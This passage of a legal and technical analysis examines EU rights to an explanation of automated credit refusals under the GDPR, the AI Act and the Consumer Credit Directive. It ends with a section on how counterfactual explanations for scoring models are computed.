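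The stronger argument is about purpose, because people cannot properly use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. From this and recital 71, the Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. Its adviser, the Advocate General, had taken the same view in *Opinion of Advocate General* (Richard de la Tour, 2024). A lender that sends every refused applicant the same leaflet about its scoring would explain at most the mechanism, not the applicant's own result.

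Disclosing an algorithm or other complex formula does not meet the requirement on its own, and neither does describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court also cited guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities, under which a controller should find simple ways to tell people the reasoning or criteria behind a decision and need not disclose the full algorithm. A difficult calculation does not excuse a lender from giving an explanation, so a lender that uses a boosted model of several hundred trees has the same duty to explain as one that uses a scorecard.

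A controller may still send a formula, because the judgment concerns the *mere* communication of a *complex* one. The four-input formula for the example applicant is short enough that many people could follow it if somebody explained the terms, so a table of the points would probably do much to explain the score, though a table with 80 rows might not.

The words "actually applied" address the contradiction in CK's case. If the bureau sent the phone operator one profile and told CK about another, she is entitled to see the profile the operator received. The bureau must also explain how it arrived at that profile and why it differs from the result the bureau attributed to "equal weighting". An explanation therefore has to describe the calculation that produced the refusal. If the lender told the example applicant that it had weighted all four inputs equally, the statement would be short and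 easy to understand but false, since the weights run from 0.1 to 1.0.

The CJEU did not go through the expert's list item by item. Its reasoning bears on the items as follows:

| Information | What follows from the judgment |
|---|---|
| CK's personal data behind the score | She can obtain them under the opening words of Article 15(1), and check that they are correct |
| The profile that the phone operator received | She has a right of access to it |
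| The mathematical formula | Sending a complex formula is not enough, and the bureau need not always disclose the full algorithm |
| CK's value for each factor, and the intervals | No specific ruling |
| Scores from the surrounding twelve months | If they contain other people's data or trade secrets, they go to an authority or court, which decides what she may see |

A small change of wording suggests that the judges wanted a less detailed explanation than the expert did. They summarised the question as whether people can demand an "exhaustive explanation" of the procedure and principles, but their answer leaves out "exhaustive". The values and intervals could still be relevant information in a particular case, and a national court could order a bureau to disclose them.

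For the example applicant, a suitable answer might say that the lender used income, debt, missed payments and years in the present job, and that income and job tenure raise the score while debt and missed payments lower it. It might add that the missed payment counted as much as 4,000 euros of extra debt, and that the total score was 1.2 below the cut-off. These few lines would show the applicant which data the lender used and how they led to the refusal, so the applicant could spot a payment wrongly recorded as missed and contest the refusal on that ground.

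### How much the Court said about changed data

One paragraph of the judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU wrote that, in a case of profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her the extent to which a variation in the personal data used "would have led to a different result".

Lenders who want to answer every request with a single counterfactual can cite this paragraph of the judgment as good authority. It shows that the Court sees information about how different data would have changed a score as a legitimate way to explain that score, even though such information does not reveal the formula. A national ruling that dismissed counterfactuals as irrelevant in principle would be hard to reconcile with it.

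But the Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient, so the Vienna court could also find it insufficient. The Court added "inter alia", which leaves room for other forms of explanation, and no controller has to use this one. The Court did not repeat the point in the formal ruling at the end of the judgment, which answers the questions referred to it.

It is also uncertain what the information would be sufficient for. The Court uses "transparent and intelligible" to describe the form of an explanation. The content is the procedure and principles actually applied, and under the preceding paragraph of the judgment, the description must let people understand which of their data the controller used. On a narrow reading, a statement about changed data meets the requirements of form, but the controller must still identify the data and explain how it used them.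 On a generous reading, the Court was giving an example of a complete explanation. The generous reading makes better sense of the word "sufficiently", but the narrow one fits better with the rest of the judgment, so it is the safer assumption for a lender.

The phrase "the extent to which" also leaves unclear how many inputs the lender must cover. Suppose the lender tells the example applicant only that an income of 3,600 euros would have been enough. The applicant does not learn that paying off the whole debt of 6,000 euros would also have led to approval, or that a clean payment record alone would not have been enough, since it would have raised the score only from −1.2 to −0.4. The paragraph refers to the personal data taken into account, without limiting this to one item, so a court could well expect the lender to explain all four inputs. It could also accept the sentence about income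 alone.

The Court also did not require that the applicant be able to make the change. A statement that a younger applicant would have received the loan describes how a variation in the data would have changed the result, and it could help someone contest the decision. The judgment links the explanation to the rights to express a view and to contest the decision, and it does not mention advice on how to succeed in a later application.

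### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both cited trade secrecy as a reason to say little about their scores. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been protected by reasonable steps on the part of its holder. The weights in a scoring model can easily meet this definition.

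The CJEU accepted that the right of access has limits, because the GDPR requires a balance between data protection and other rights. But a bureau cannot strike that balance itself. If it believes that an explanation would contain trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

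Under § 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act, people generally had no right of access if access would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot prescribe the outcome of the case-by-case balancing that EU law requires. It had used the same argument about German law in the SCHUFA judgment.

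This helps applicants, because a bureau can no longer end the discussion by citing a trade secret. It also partly addresses the Vienna court's worry about false explanations, because someone other than the bureau can compare the explanation with the model. But the applicant may never see the evidence and has to trust the authority's assessment. Making that assessment takes time and expertise, and the Vienna court itself needed an expert. CK first won in court in October 2019, and the CJEU was still clarifying what she was entitled to more than five years later.

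The judgment also leaves unclear whether a bureau must send its secrets to an authority when the applicant has not complained to anyone. Read literally, it requires this whenever a bureau wants to withhold something, which would produce a large volume of files because bureaus receive many access requests. The Court may have had only pending cases in mind, since CK's case was already before a judge. In most cases a bureau can avoid the problem by giving an explanation that contains no secrets, which is easier because the Court prefers simple and concise information.

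### From Luxembourg back to the national courts

In a preliminary ruling, the CJEU interprets EU law, and the national court that asked the question decides the dispute. The interpretation also guides courts and authorities in the other member states. In CK's case, the Vienna court had to determine what exactly Dun & Bradstreet had to do, including whether it was enough to state how different data would have changed the result. In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court had to examine the legal basis for SCHUFA's scoring.

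Two issues are likely to matter most when national judges apply the rulings to other lenders. The first is evidence of how strongly a lender relies on a bureau's score, because an applicant who cannot show this may fail before the court considers the content of the explanation. The second is whether Article 15(1)(h) covers other kinds of profiling too. Its words "at least in those cases" suggest that it may, which could help applicants who lack that evidence, but the CJEU's 2025 answer covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22(1).

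It is also unclear how much detail counts as relevant. "Procedure and principles" is an abstract standard, and two courts could apply it to the same scorecard and disagree about whether the applicant should receive the points for each factor. This kind of disagreement had already arisen in CK's case, where the Federal Administrative Court found "equal weighting" insufficient but the city of Vienna was satisfied without any further information.

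### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, writes that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, describes a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Both organisations are critical of the package.

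Article 15(1)(h) refers to the automated decisions in Article 22(1), so if lawmakers narrowed that category, fewer refusals would carry a right to an explanation. If they only widened the exceptions in Article 22, lenders could lawfully automate more decisions but would still have to explain them.

The larger change met resistance in the Council, which represents the member states. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found in March that a compromise text appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still deals with the exception for contracts and appears to let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. That would help online lenders, because a bank can hardly argue that no employee could assess a small loan.

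The May draft also addressed abusive requests for access, such as those made to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. Such a rule should pose little risk to an applicant who only wants to know why a bank refused them credit.

The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change. Parliament has been slower. It paused its negotiations because of a split within the EPP, its largest political group, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv (*Digital Omnibus*).

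*McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reports that talks between the institutions had not begun by late November. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, hoped that Parliament would have a position in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, expected Parliament's negotiations to run beyond February. Until an agreed text takes effect, applicants can rely on Articles 15 and 22 as the CJEU has interpreted them.

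## Which right a refused applicant can use

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers fully automated decisions and scores that nearly always determine the outcome. If a loan officer has real influence over the refusal, the applicant may get no explanation under the GDPR. The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive both cover such refusals. For an ordinary consumer loan, the directive is the easiest law to use because it has the fewest conditions. Article 86 of the AI Act probably matters more for mortgages and for business loans to freelancers, which the directive doesn't cover.

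### Who can use Article 86

The AI Act gives a right to explanation to people affected by decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The text on the AI Act Service Desk also sets conditions on who took the decision, what it was based on and how it affects the person.

The decision must be one "taken by the deployer". A refusal by a bank that scores applicants with its own model clearly qualifies. A refusal based on a credit bureau's score is harder to classify, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat the bureau as the deployer. On a literal reading, the applicant then could not get an explanation from either company, because the bureau did not refuse the loan and the bank did not deploy the system.

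The Court of Justice closed the same gap in the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision, and it could do the same under the AI Act. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025) already gives the calculation of a score for a loan application as an example of a decision. The Research Institute, a Viennese centre for digital rights, wrote this manual for Austria's consumer protection ministry. This problem does not arise if the bank feeds the bureau's score into its own AI model, because the bank is the deployer of that model.

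Article 86 also applies only to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of the system. It omits the word "solely", which limits Article 22 of the GDPR. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an article from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure. It infers that this role can range from advisory to fully determinative. This is convincing, since the system's role is mostly of interest when people also took part in the decision.

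According to the Research Institute, the output must at least be relevant to the decision and not play a subordinate part. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. That word is not in the article, and lenders could use it to argue that the right does not apply when the output was not the main basis for a decision, which is presumably not what BEUC wants.

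If a loan officer sees the example applicant's score of −1.2, reads the file and agrees with the system's output, the refusal is based on that output and Article 86 covers it. If the officer refuses because the employer named on the form has never heard of the applicant, the score had little effect on the decision and the right probably does not apply.

Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the applicant, and the applicant must believe that this effect is adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc expects courts to interpret legal and similarly significant effects as they do in the GDPR, so a refused loan should qualify. Whether the impact is adverse depends on the applicant's own view, so a lender cannot simply reply that it sees no harm. The Research Institute advises people to say in their request how the decision affects them. A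 refused borrower could mention discrimination or the use of wrong personal data, and BEUC also counts consumer protection as a fundamental right. It is unclear how closely a court would examine such a claim, but the wording suggests not very closely.

### What the deployer has to explain

The applicant can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. One is "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". According to the Research Institute, this includes what the system did, how much its output counted, and whether an employee could correct the result and did so. A bank might tell the example applicant that its system calculated a score of −1.2, that employees review only applications with scores between −0.5 and 0, and that nobody reviewed this one. A complete copy of the scoring formula would not show which applications employees review.

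The deployer must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken". According to the Research Institute, these include the key criteria and their weighting, the applicant's own data, earlier decisions such as a score, and the consequences for the applicant. The article itself does not mention weights or data, so a bank could argue that debt and a missed payment were the main elements of the refusal and that it need not say how much each counted.

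In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice interpreted "meaningful information" in the light of what people need to use their other rights, and BEUC responds that "meaningful" has the same sense in Article 86. Recital 171 of the AI Act supports this reading. AlgoSoc quotes its statement that the explanation should "provide a basis on which the affected persons are able to exercise their rights". An applicant who knows only that debt counted against them can hardly judge whether the refusal is worth contesting.

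BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight. The wording is hard to read that broadly. Whether a human took part is relevant to the system's role, but bias test results describe the system in general rather than its role in one refusal. A lender also has little reason to volunteer evidence of its own breaches.

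Article 86 sets no deadline and prescribes no form for the request. The Research Institute recommends making it in writing and, by analogy with the GDPR, expects a free answer within a month. It thinks deployers should also reply when the right does not apply. BEUC similarly wants official guidelines under which deployers who refuse a request give their reasons within a short, fixed time. It would also like deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Under Article 86(2), EU or national law can restrict the right. The Research Institute gives trade secrets as an example but adds that a company may not withhold everything on that ground.

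An applicant may not know that they can ask for an explanation. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk AI system, but lawmakers postponed this requirement to December 2027. The Research Institute argues that deployers must also tell people about the right in Article 86, because people can't use a right they don't know about. That is sensible advice for lenders, but Article 86 doesn't require it.

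### Complaints and penalties

If the deployer ignores the request or answers it badly, the applicant can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises compliance with the AI Act. Any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain. They need no special legal interest, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

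The complaint may not achieve much for the person who makes it. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, but the complainant is not entitled to a ruling on their own refusal. CK, by contrast, obtained an order in her own case under the GDPR. BEUC wants guidelines that set out a request for an explanation, followed by a complaint if the answer suggests a breach. This would probably give the authorities better complaints, but would not oblige them to decide individual cases.

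Other remedies remain open, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170* page. Consumer organisations that qualify under EU law can bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act under Article 110, which the Omnibus brought into application on 27 July 2026. The Research Institute also considers it conceivable that Article 86 could support claims for damages under national law by people who have no contract with the deployer. Refused applicants usually have no such contract.

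National law determines the penalty for breaching Article 86. Article 99(4) of the AI Act sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed provisions. The list includes Article 26, on the duties of deployers, but not Article 86. The Omnibus added only an item on duties along the AI supply chain. A bank could therefore face this fine for failing to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but not for refusing to explain what the system did.

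The breach can still carry a penalty. The European Union rewrote the first paragraph of Article 99 in July 2026, and member states must now set penalties for "any infringement" by operators. The new text expressly allows administrative fines and requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. One country could still set a heavy fine for ignoring a request under Article 86 while another relies on warnings.

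### The right in the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, the European Union's *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), requires a lender to assess every consumer thoroughly before concluding a credit agreement. Under paragraph 8, if the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", the consumer has a right to human intervention by the lender. This consists of:

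- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision;
- the chance to express a point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan, if the consumer requests one.

As Górski points out, Article 18(8) of the directive requires only that automated processing was involved, a much lower threshold than the GDPR's. It does not require an AI system, so it covers even a simple points table run on a computer. The applicant can therefore ignore the dispute over logistic regression and the AI Act's grace period for existing models.

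The lender must provide the explanation even if a bureau calculated the score. The lender may not know how the bureau calculated it, which was the problem in the SCHUFA case, but the directive makes no exception for that. Lenders will probably have to get the information from bureaus by contract.

The required content of the explanation is less clear. Górski finds the terms "logic", "significance" and "effects" vague, and notes that they could cover anything from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. Recital 56, in the preamble of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), narrows this somewhat by referring to the "main variables" as well as the logic and risks. For the example applicant, the main variables would surely include all four inputs, because there are only four. The recital does not define "risks", which might include the chance that the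 data are out of date or that the model makes errors for people with unusual records.

Because the explanation is part of a right to human intervention, an automatically generated letter may not be enough on its own. A lender could reasonably let software draft the letter, but the applicant should be able to reach someone who can discuss it.

The explanation is useful partly because it can reveal a breach of Article 18. Under that article, a lender's assessment may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records, and it may not rely exclusively on a person's credit history. If a lender explains that it refuses everyone whose bureau score is below 500, and that score is based only on credit history, the applicant could argue that the assessment was unlawful.

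The chance to state a view can also change the result. If the example applicant's bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, correcting the entry alone still leaves the score at −0.4. If the form also left out 400 euros of monthly income from a second job, adding that income brings the score to 0 and the lender approves the loan. But a reviewer cannot approve a loan out of sympathy, because Article 18(6) allows one only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. Recital 56 also confirms that a review need not result in credit.

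A lender that refuses credit must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. It must also say that the assessment was based on automated processing, if it was, and explain the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The AI Act contains no comparable duty to tell people about Article 86. Under recital 88 of the directive (Council of the EU, 2023), consumers should also have access to cheaper, out-of-court resolution of disputes over creditworthiness assessments, even before there is a contract.

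### Which loans the directive covers

The directive covers consumer credit of up to 100,000 euros. It includes loans below 200 euros, interest-free credit, overdrafts and "buy now, pay later" schemes, many of which the 2008 directive left out. It also covers leasing if the customer has an option or a duty to buy.

The directive does not cover pure rental agreements or contracts for continuing services, such as insurance, that the customer pays for in monthly instalments. It also exempts interest-free deferred payment that a shop offers for up to 50 days without a third party providing the credit, although the limit for large online sellers is 14 days. Recital 14 allows member states to apply the same rules to credit outside the directive's scope, so national law may cover more applicants.

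Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). The Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to notify it that they had fully transposed the directive, as the Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* reports. The European Commission's *JAN2026-NON-COM CYCLE* (2026), which lists cases against Estonia, dates the proceedings to January 2026.

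The figure of 23 states is a poor guide to what borrowers can do now. A state can have most of the rules in force and still owe the Commission a complete notification. Germany was among the 23 and has since passed its act. France was too, although *Mapping EU Legislation*, a tracker by the regulatory information company Vixio, lists it as having fully transposed the directive in September 2025.

If a state has no law implementing the directive, an applicant generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private bank. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot always find a right to an explanation in a statute that does not mention one. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, so they do not need a national law to give them effect against a private bank.

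### Does Article 86 apply to credit at all?

Under Article 86(3), the right applies "only to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes from this that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring and that Article 18(8) of the directive is the central provision. This is close to correct for consumer loans. Lawmakers adopted the directive in October 2023, eight months before the AI Act, so when they adopted the Act they knew that most borrowers would already have a right to an explanation.

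This reading goes too far if it is applied to all credit scoring. Article 86 names one category of Annex III systems that it excludes, critical infrastructure, and lawmakers could have added credit scoring if they wanted to exclude it too. The words "to the extent" also require a comparison of what each law gives the particular applicant. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage, that person has no right under Article 18(8), so the directive can hardly displace their right under the AI Act.

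AlgoSoc treats Article 86 as a way to fill gaps, which fits the wording better. In its view, the GDPR right takes precedence, and Article 86 becomes relevant when the GDPR right does not apply, mainly because people took part in the decision. AlgoSoc discusses only the GDPR, but the same reasoning works for the directive.

BEUC describes the explanation rights in different EU laws as "complementary safeguards" and recommends that guidelines clarify how they interact. It stresses that Article 86 of the AI Act does not limit duties under other laws. The Act supports this, since Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected and Article 2(9), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does the same for other consumer protection rules. Article 86 therefore cannot take away an applicant's rights under the GDPR or consumer credit law.

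But BEUC concedes in a footnote to its paper that Article 86 will not apply if the GDPR explanation does. Its position is therefore much closer to AlgoSoc's than its language about complementary laws suggests. BEUC's comparison covers the GDPR and the Digital Services Act but not the Consumer Credit Directive, so BEUC does not answer Górski's point about consumer loans.

Even if two rights overlap, they may not cover exactly the same information:

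| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Solely automated, including a score with a determining role | Any automated processing in the assessment | Decision on the basis of the output |
| System | Any | Any | High-risk AI system |
| Who explains | Controller | Lender | Deployer |
| Content | Procedure and principles actually applied, significance and consequences | The assessment, its logic and risks, significance and effects on the decision | Role of the system, main elements of the decision |

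The "effects on the decision" in the directive are very close to the system's role under the AI Act. The Act's "main elements of the decision" might be slightly broader than the directive's explanation, which concerns the creditworthiness assessment. If a bank refused somebody partly because of the score and partly because it had stopped lending for used cars, Article 86 would seem to require it to mention both reasons. Under the wording "to the extent", the applicant could use Article 86 for the part that the directive's explanation leaves out. A court might find this distinction too fine, and a lender can avoid the argument by giving both reasons.

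If a country has missed the deadline for implementing Article 18(8), EU law still literally "provides" the right, because the directive is EU law. The applicant would then be unable to use Article 86, even though they cannot enforce the directive's right against the bank. A court that considered the purpose of Article 86 would probably avoid this result and let the applicant use the AI Act.

### Six refusals compared

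The table applies the gap-filling interpretation to different kinds of refusal. It assumes that the directive is in national law and that the AI Act covers the scoring system. The Act will not cover most credit models before December 2027.

| Refusal | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan, fully automated | Yes | Yes | Adds little or nothing |
| Consumer loan, employee decides with the help of a score | Only if the score plays a determining role | Yes | Adds little |
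| Mortgage, employee decides with the help of a score | Only if the score plays a determining role | No | Yes |
| Business loan to a freelancer, employee decides with the help of a score | Only if the score plays a determining role | No | Yes |
| Phone contract, fully automated credit check | Yes | Only if the contract includes credit | Adds little |
| Tenancy, landlord looks at a bureau score | Only if the score plays a determining role | No | Uncertain |

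Article 86 makes the clearest difference for mortgages. The Consumer Credit Directive excludes loans secured on a home or used to buy one, which fall under Directive 2014/17/EU, the Mortgage Credit Directive. The Mortgage Credit Directive requires a lender to tell a refused applicant if the decision was based on automated processing, but it has no equivalent of Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. The GDPR often will not help either, since staff at the German banks that BaFin studied took part in decisions on building loans.

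An applicant in this position probably has no EU right to an explanation of the refusal today, and will not get one from Article 86 while the bank keeps using an old model. The right to an explanation is therefore currently weakest for the largest loan that most people ever apply for. However, the Consumer Credit Directive covers a loan for renovating a home, even above 100,000 euros, if the loan is not secured by a mortgage or similar security.

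Freelancers who borrow for their business are in much the same position as mortgage applicants. Point 5(b) of Annex III can cover the system that scores them, but they are not acting as consumers.

The phone contract in CK's case was for a continuing service, so the directive would not have covered it. If a customer also pays for a handset in instalments over two years, the instalments probably count as credit and the directive may apply. If an employee of the phone company makes the decision, Article 86 could apply where the GDPR does not, provided that the company is a deployer and does not just buy a bureau's score.

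The same proviso is a bigger obstacle for tenants. Usually a bureau runs the system and a landlord decides, so nobody clearly fits "taken by the deployer". A large housing company that scores applicants with its own AI system would fit, but a private individual might not, because the AI Act exempts deployers who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The tenant's best chance may be the SCHUFA ruling, which concerns contracts in general, not just loans. But the tenant would have to show that landlords draw strongly on the score, and a landlord who also looks at payslips and meets applicants can plausibly deny this.

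For a consumer loan refused now, the applicant can ask the lender for an explanation under the national version of Article 18(8) and cite Article 15 of the GDPR in the same letter. The Research Institute considers the relationship between Article 86 and the GDPR unsettled and recommends asserting both, so adding Article 86 does no harm. If the refusal was based on a database, recital 57 of the directive says the lender should also name the database, free of charge, and disclose the result and the categories of data taken into account. The applicant then knows which bureau to ask about the score.

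## How a counterfactual explanation is computed

When a lender uses a complex model, it needs a program to find counterfactual explanations. The program searches altered versions of the applicant's record for one that the model would accept and that differs as little as possible from the real one. Much of the difficulty is in deciding how to measure that difference.

### The original formula

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into a minimisation problem, in a paper that also argues that such explanations suit the GDPR. The program looks for the altered record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

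λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the applicant's real record, and x′ is an altered version of it.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record, such as a score.
- y′ is the target output, such as the lender's cut-off.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two records.
- λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much a missed target counts compared with distance.

The first term is zero if the altered record hits the target, and it grows with the square of the gap between the model's output and the target. The second is zero if nothing changes. With a small λ, the sum of the two terms is lowest when the record is left almost as it is, even though the result would still be a refusal. With a large λ, nearly any change that reaches the target gives a lower sum than missing it. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem, raise λ and solve it again until the output is close enough to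 y′.

For the distance, they take the change in each input, divide it by that input's typical spread, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| / MAD₂ + …

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To get the MAD of income, the lender takes the median income of its applicants, works out how far each applicant's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences. If changes weren't divided by the MAD, a change of one euro would count as much as a change of one year. A few very rich applicants hardly affect the MAD, which is an advantage over the standard deviation.

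### The example applicant's income

Suppose that only income can change and that its MAD is 500 euros. Let z be the rise in monthly income, in thousand euros. The applicant's score is −1.2 and each extra thousand euros adds 1.0, so the new score is −1.2 + z. The target is 0 and the distance is z / 0.5, or 2z. The program therefore has to minimise

λ(z − 1.2)² + 2z

The minimum lies where the slope, 2λ(z − 1.2) + 2, is zero, which gives z = 1.2 − 1/λ. If λ is below about 0.83, this value is negative and the best choice is to change nothing.

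| λ | Income (euros) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,400 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 2,600 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 3,500 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 3,590 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 3,599 | −0.001 |

The answer approaches 3,600 euros, the correct income, but never reaches it. If the program stopped at λ = 100, the lender would wrongly tell the applicant that 3,590 euros would have been enough. The lender can avoid this by aiming slightly above the cut-off, or by rounding up and running the result through the model again.

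If other inputs can change too, the explanation the applicant gets depends on the spread of each input. Closing the gap through income alone gives a distance of 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4. Closing it through debt means repaying all 6,000 euros. If the MAD of debt is 3,000 euros, the distance for repayment is 2.0, so the program recommends repayment. If the MAD is 2,000 euros, the distance is 3.0, so the program recommends a higher income. At 2,500 euros, the two distances are equal. The recommendation can therefore change with the spread of other people's debts, even if the applicant's own finances stay the same.

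The formula can also fail on credit data. Most applicants have probably missed no payments in the last year, in which case the median and the MAD are both 0 and the program would have to divide by zero. The lender has to choose another scale for such inputs, and its choice affects the explanation.

### What credit data require

On its own, the formula can produce absurd records. Wachter and colleagues show this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their entrance exam result, earlier grade average and race, which the data code as 0 or 1. With a plain squared distance, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the search left the grade averages unchanged and altered only the exam result and sometimes race.

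Some inputs should not change in a counterfactual. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) distinguishes inputs that nobody can change, such as age, from inputs that can change in only one direction, such as having a doctorate. A program can leave the first kind out of the search and restrict the second to permitted values. The lender has to write these rules because the model contains no information about which changes are possible.

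Whole numbers and categories need separate treatment, because an applicant cannot miss 0.4 payments. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once for each permitted value of a yes-or-no input and kept the nearest answer. That works for one such input, but ten would require 1,024 runs. The usual alternative is to give each category its own column, such as employee, civil servant or self-employed. The search moves these columns between 0 and 1, and the program then picks the category with the largest value. This last step can undo the approval, so the program has to check the answer again.

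The distance between two categories is also hard to define. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) counts any change of category as a distance of 1. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) does the same, and divides changes in numerical inputs by their full range in the data. A new loan purpose therefore counts as much in *NICE* as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest. The rule is simple, but it barely reflects how hard the changes are to make.

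An explanation should also change few inputs. Adding up absolute changes, as the 2017 formula does, tends to change only the input that can close the gap with the smallest change relative to its MAD. Adding up squared changes spreads the change over several inputs. For the example applicant, with MADs of 500 euros for income, 3,000 euros for debt and three years for job tenure, the absolute distance leads to one change, repaying the debt. The squared distance leads to three: about 430 euros more income, 3,090 euros less debt and a year and a half longer in the job.

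One change may not be ideal for readers, though. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviews 100 methods and describes experiments at the University of Ulm in which people rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one. Only 21 percent of the methods had been tested on users, and Keane, Kenny and colleagues knew of no study that confirmed which distance measure matches people's own sense of closeness. These measures are therefore mostly their designers' guesses about what applicants would find easy or natural.

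Finally, the altered record should resemble a real applicant's. Twelve more years in the present job would also bring the example applicant to the cut-off, but if the applicant is 27, the altered record describes somebody who started that job at 11. Wachter and colleagues point out that the same kind of search produces adversarial examples, which are pictures changed very slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them. Such a picture is very close to the original but unlike any real photograph.

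Researchers call this resemblance plausibility. They can measure it by calculating the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real records, or by fitting a statistical model that estimates how common a combination of values is. They can also use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and rebuilds them. It tends to rebuild unusual records badly, so a large error suggests that the counterfactual is implausible.

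### Gradient search

Wachter and colleagues minimise their sum by gradient descent. The program starts from a random record, calculates which small changes to the inputs would reduce the sum fastest, makes them and repeats. It may get stuck at a record that is better than similar records but far from the best, or at one that the model still rejects. They therefore run the program from several random records and keep the best result, which reduces the risk of failure but does not guarantee an answer.

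The applicant does not see inside the model, but the program that computes the counterfactual needs the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. A bank can calculate these for its own logistic regression or neural network, but usually not for a score it buys from a bureau.

Boosted trees cause a different problem. If a tree tests whether debt is above 5,000 euros, reducing a debt of 6,000 euros to 5,900 does not change the tree's output. The gradient is therefore zero, and the program cannot use it to find that a further reduction of 900 euros would help. Many of the models that lenders most want to explain have this problem.

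PermuteAttack, Hashemi and Fathi's method for credit scorecards, uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm makes many copies of the applicant's record and replaces some values in each with values from other records in the training data. It then scores each copy, rewarding closeness to approval and penalising the number and size of the changes. To create the next generation, it mixes values from these copies, choosing those with better scores more often, and makes new replacements. If no copy is approved, it relaxes the penalties. The method needs only the model's outputs and a set of real records. Every value it proposes occurs in the data, but the combination of values can still be odd, and the search may end without finding a counterfactual.

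### Exact search in scorecards and trees

A scorecard allows a more reliable method. Because the score is a plain sum, Ustun and colleagues can use an integer-programming solver, which is software that finds the best combination of whole-number choices under linear conditions. The method has four steps:

1. For each input that can change, the program lists the permitted changes, such as income rises in steps of 100 euros, and calculates the cost of each.
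2. The solver picks one item from each list, which can be "no change".
3. The chosen changes must together lift the score at least to the cut-off.
4. The solver returns the cheapest combination, or proves that none exists.

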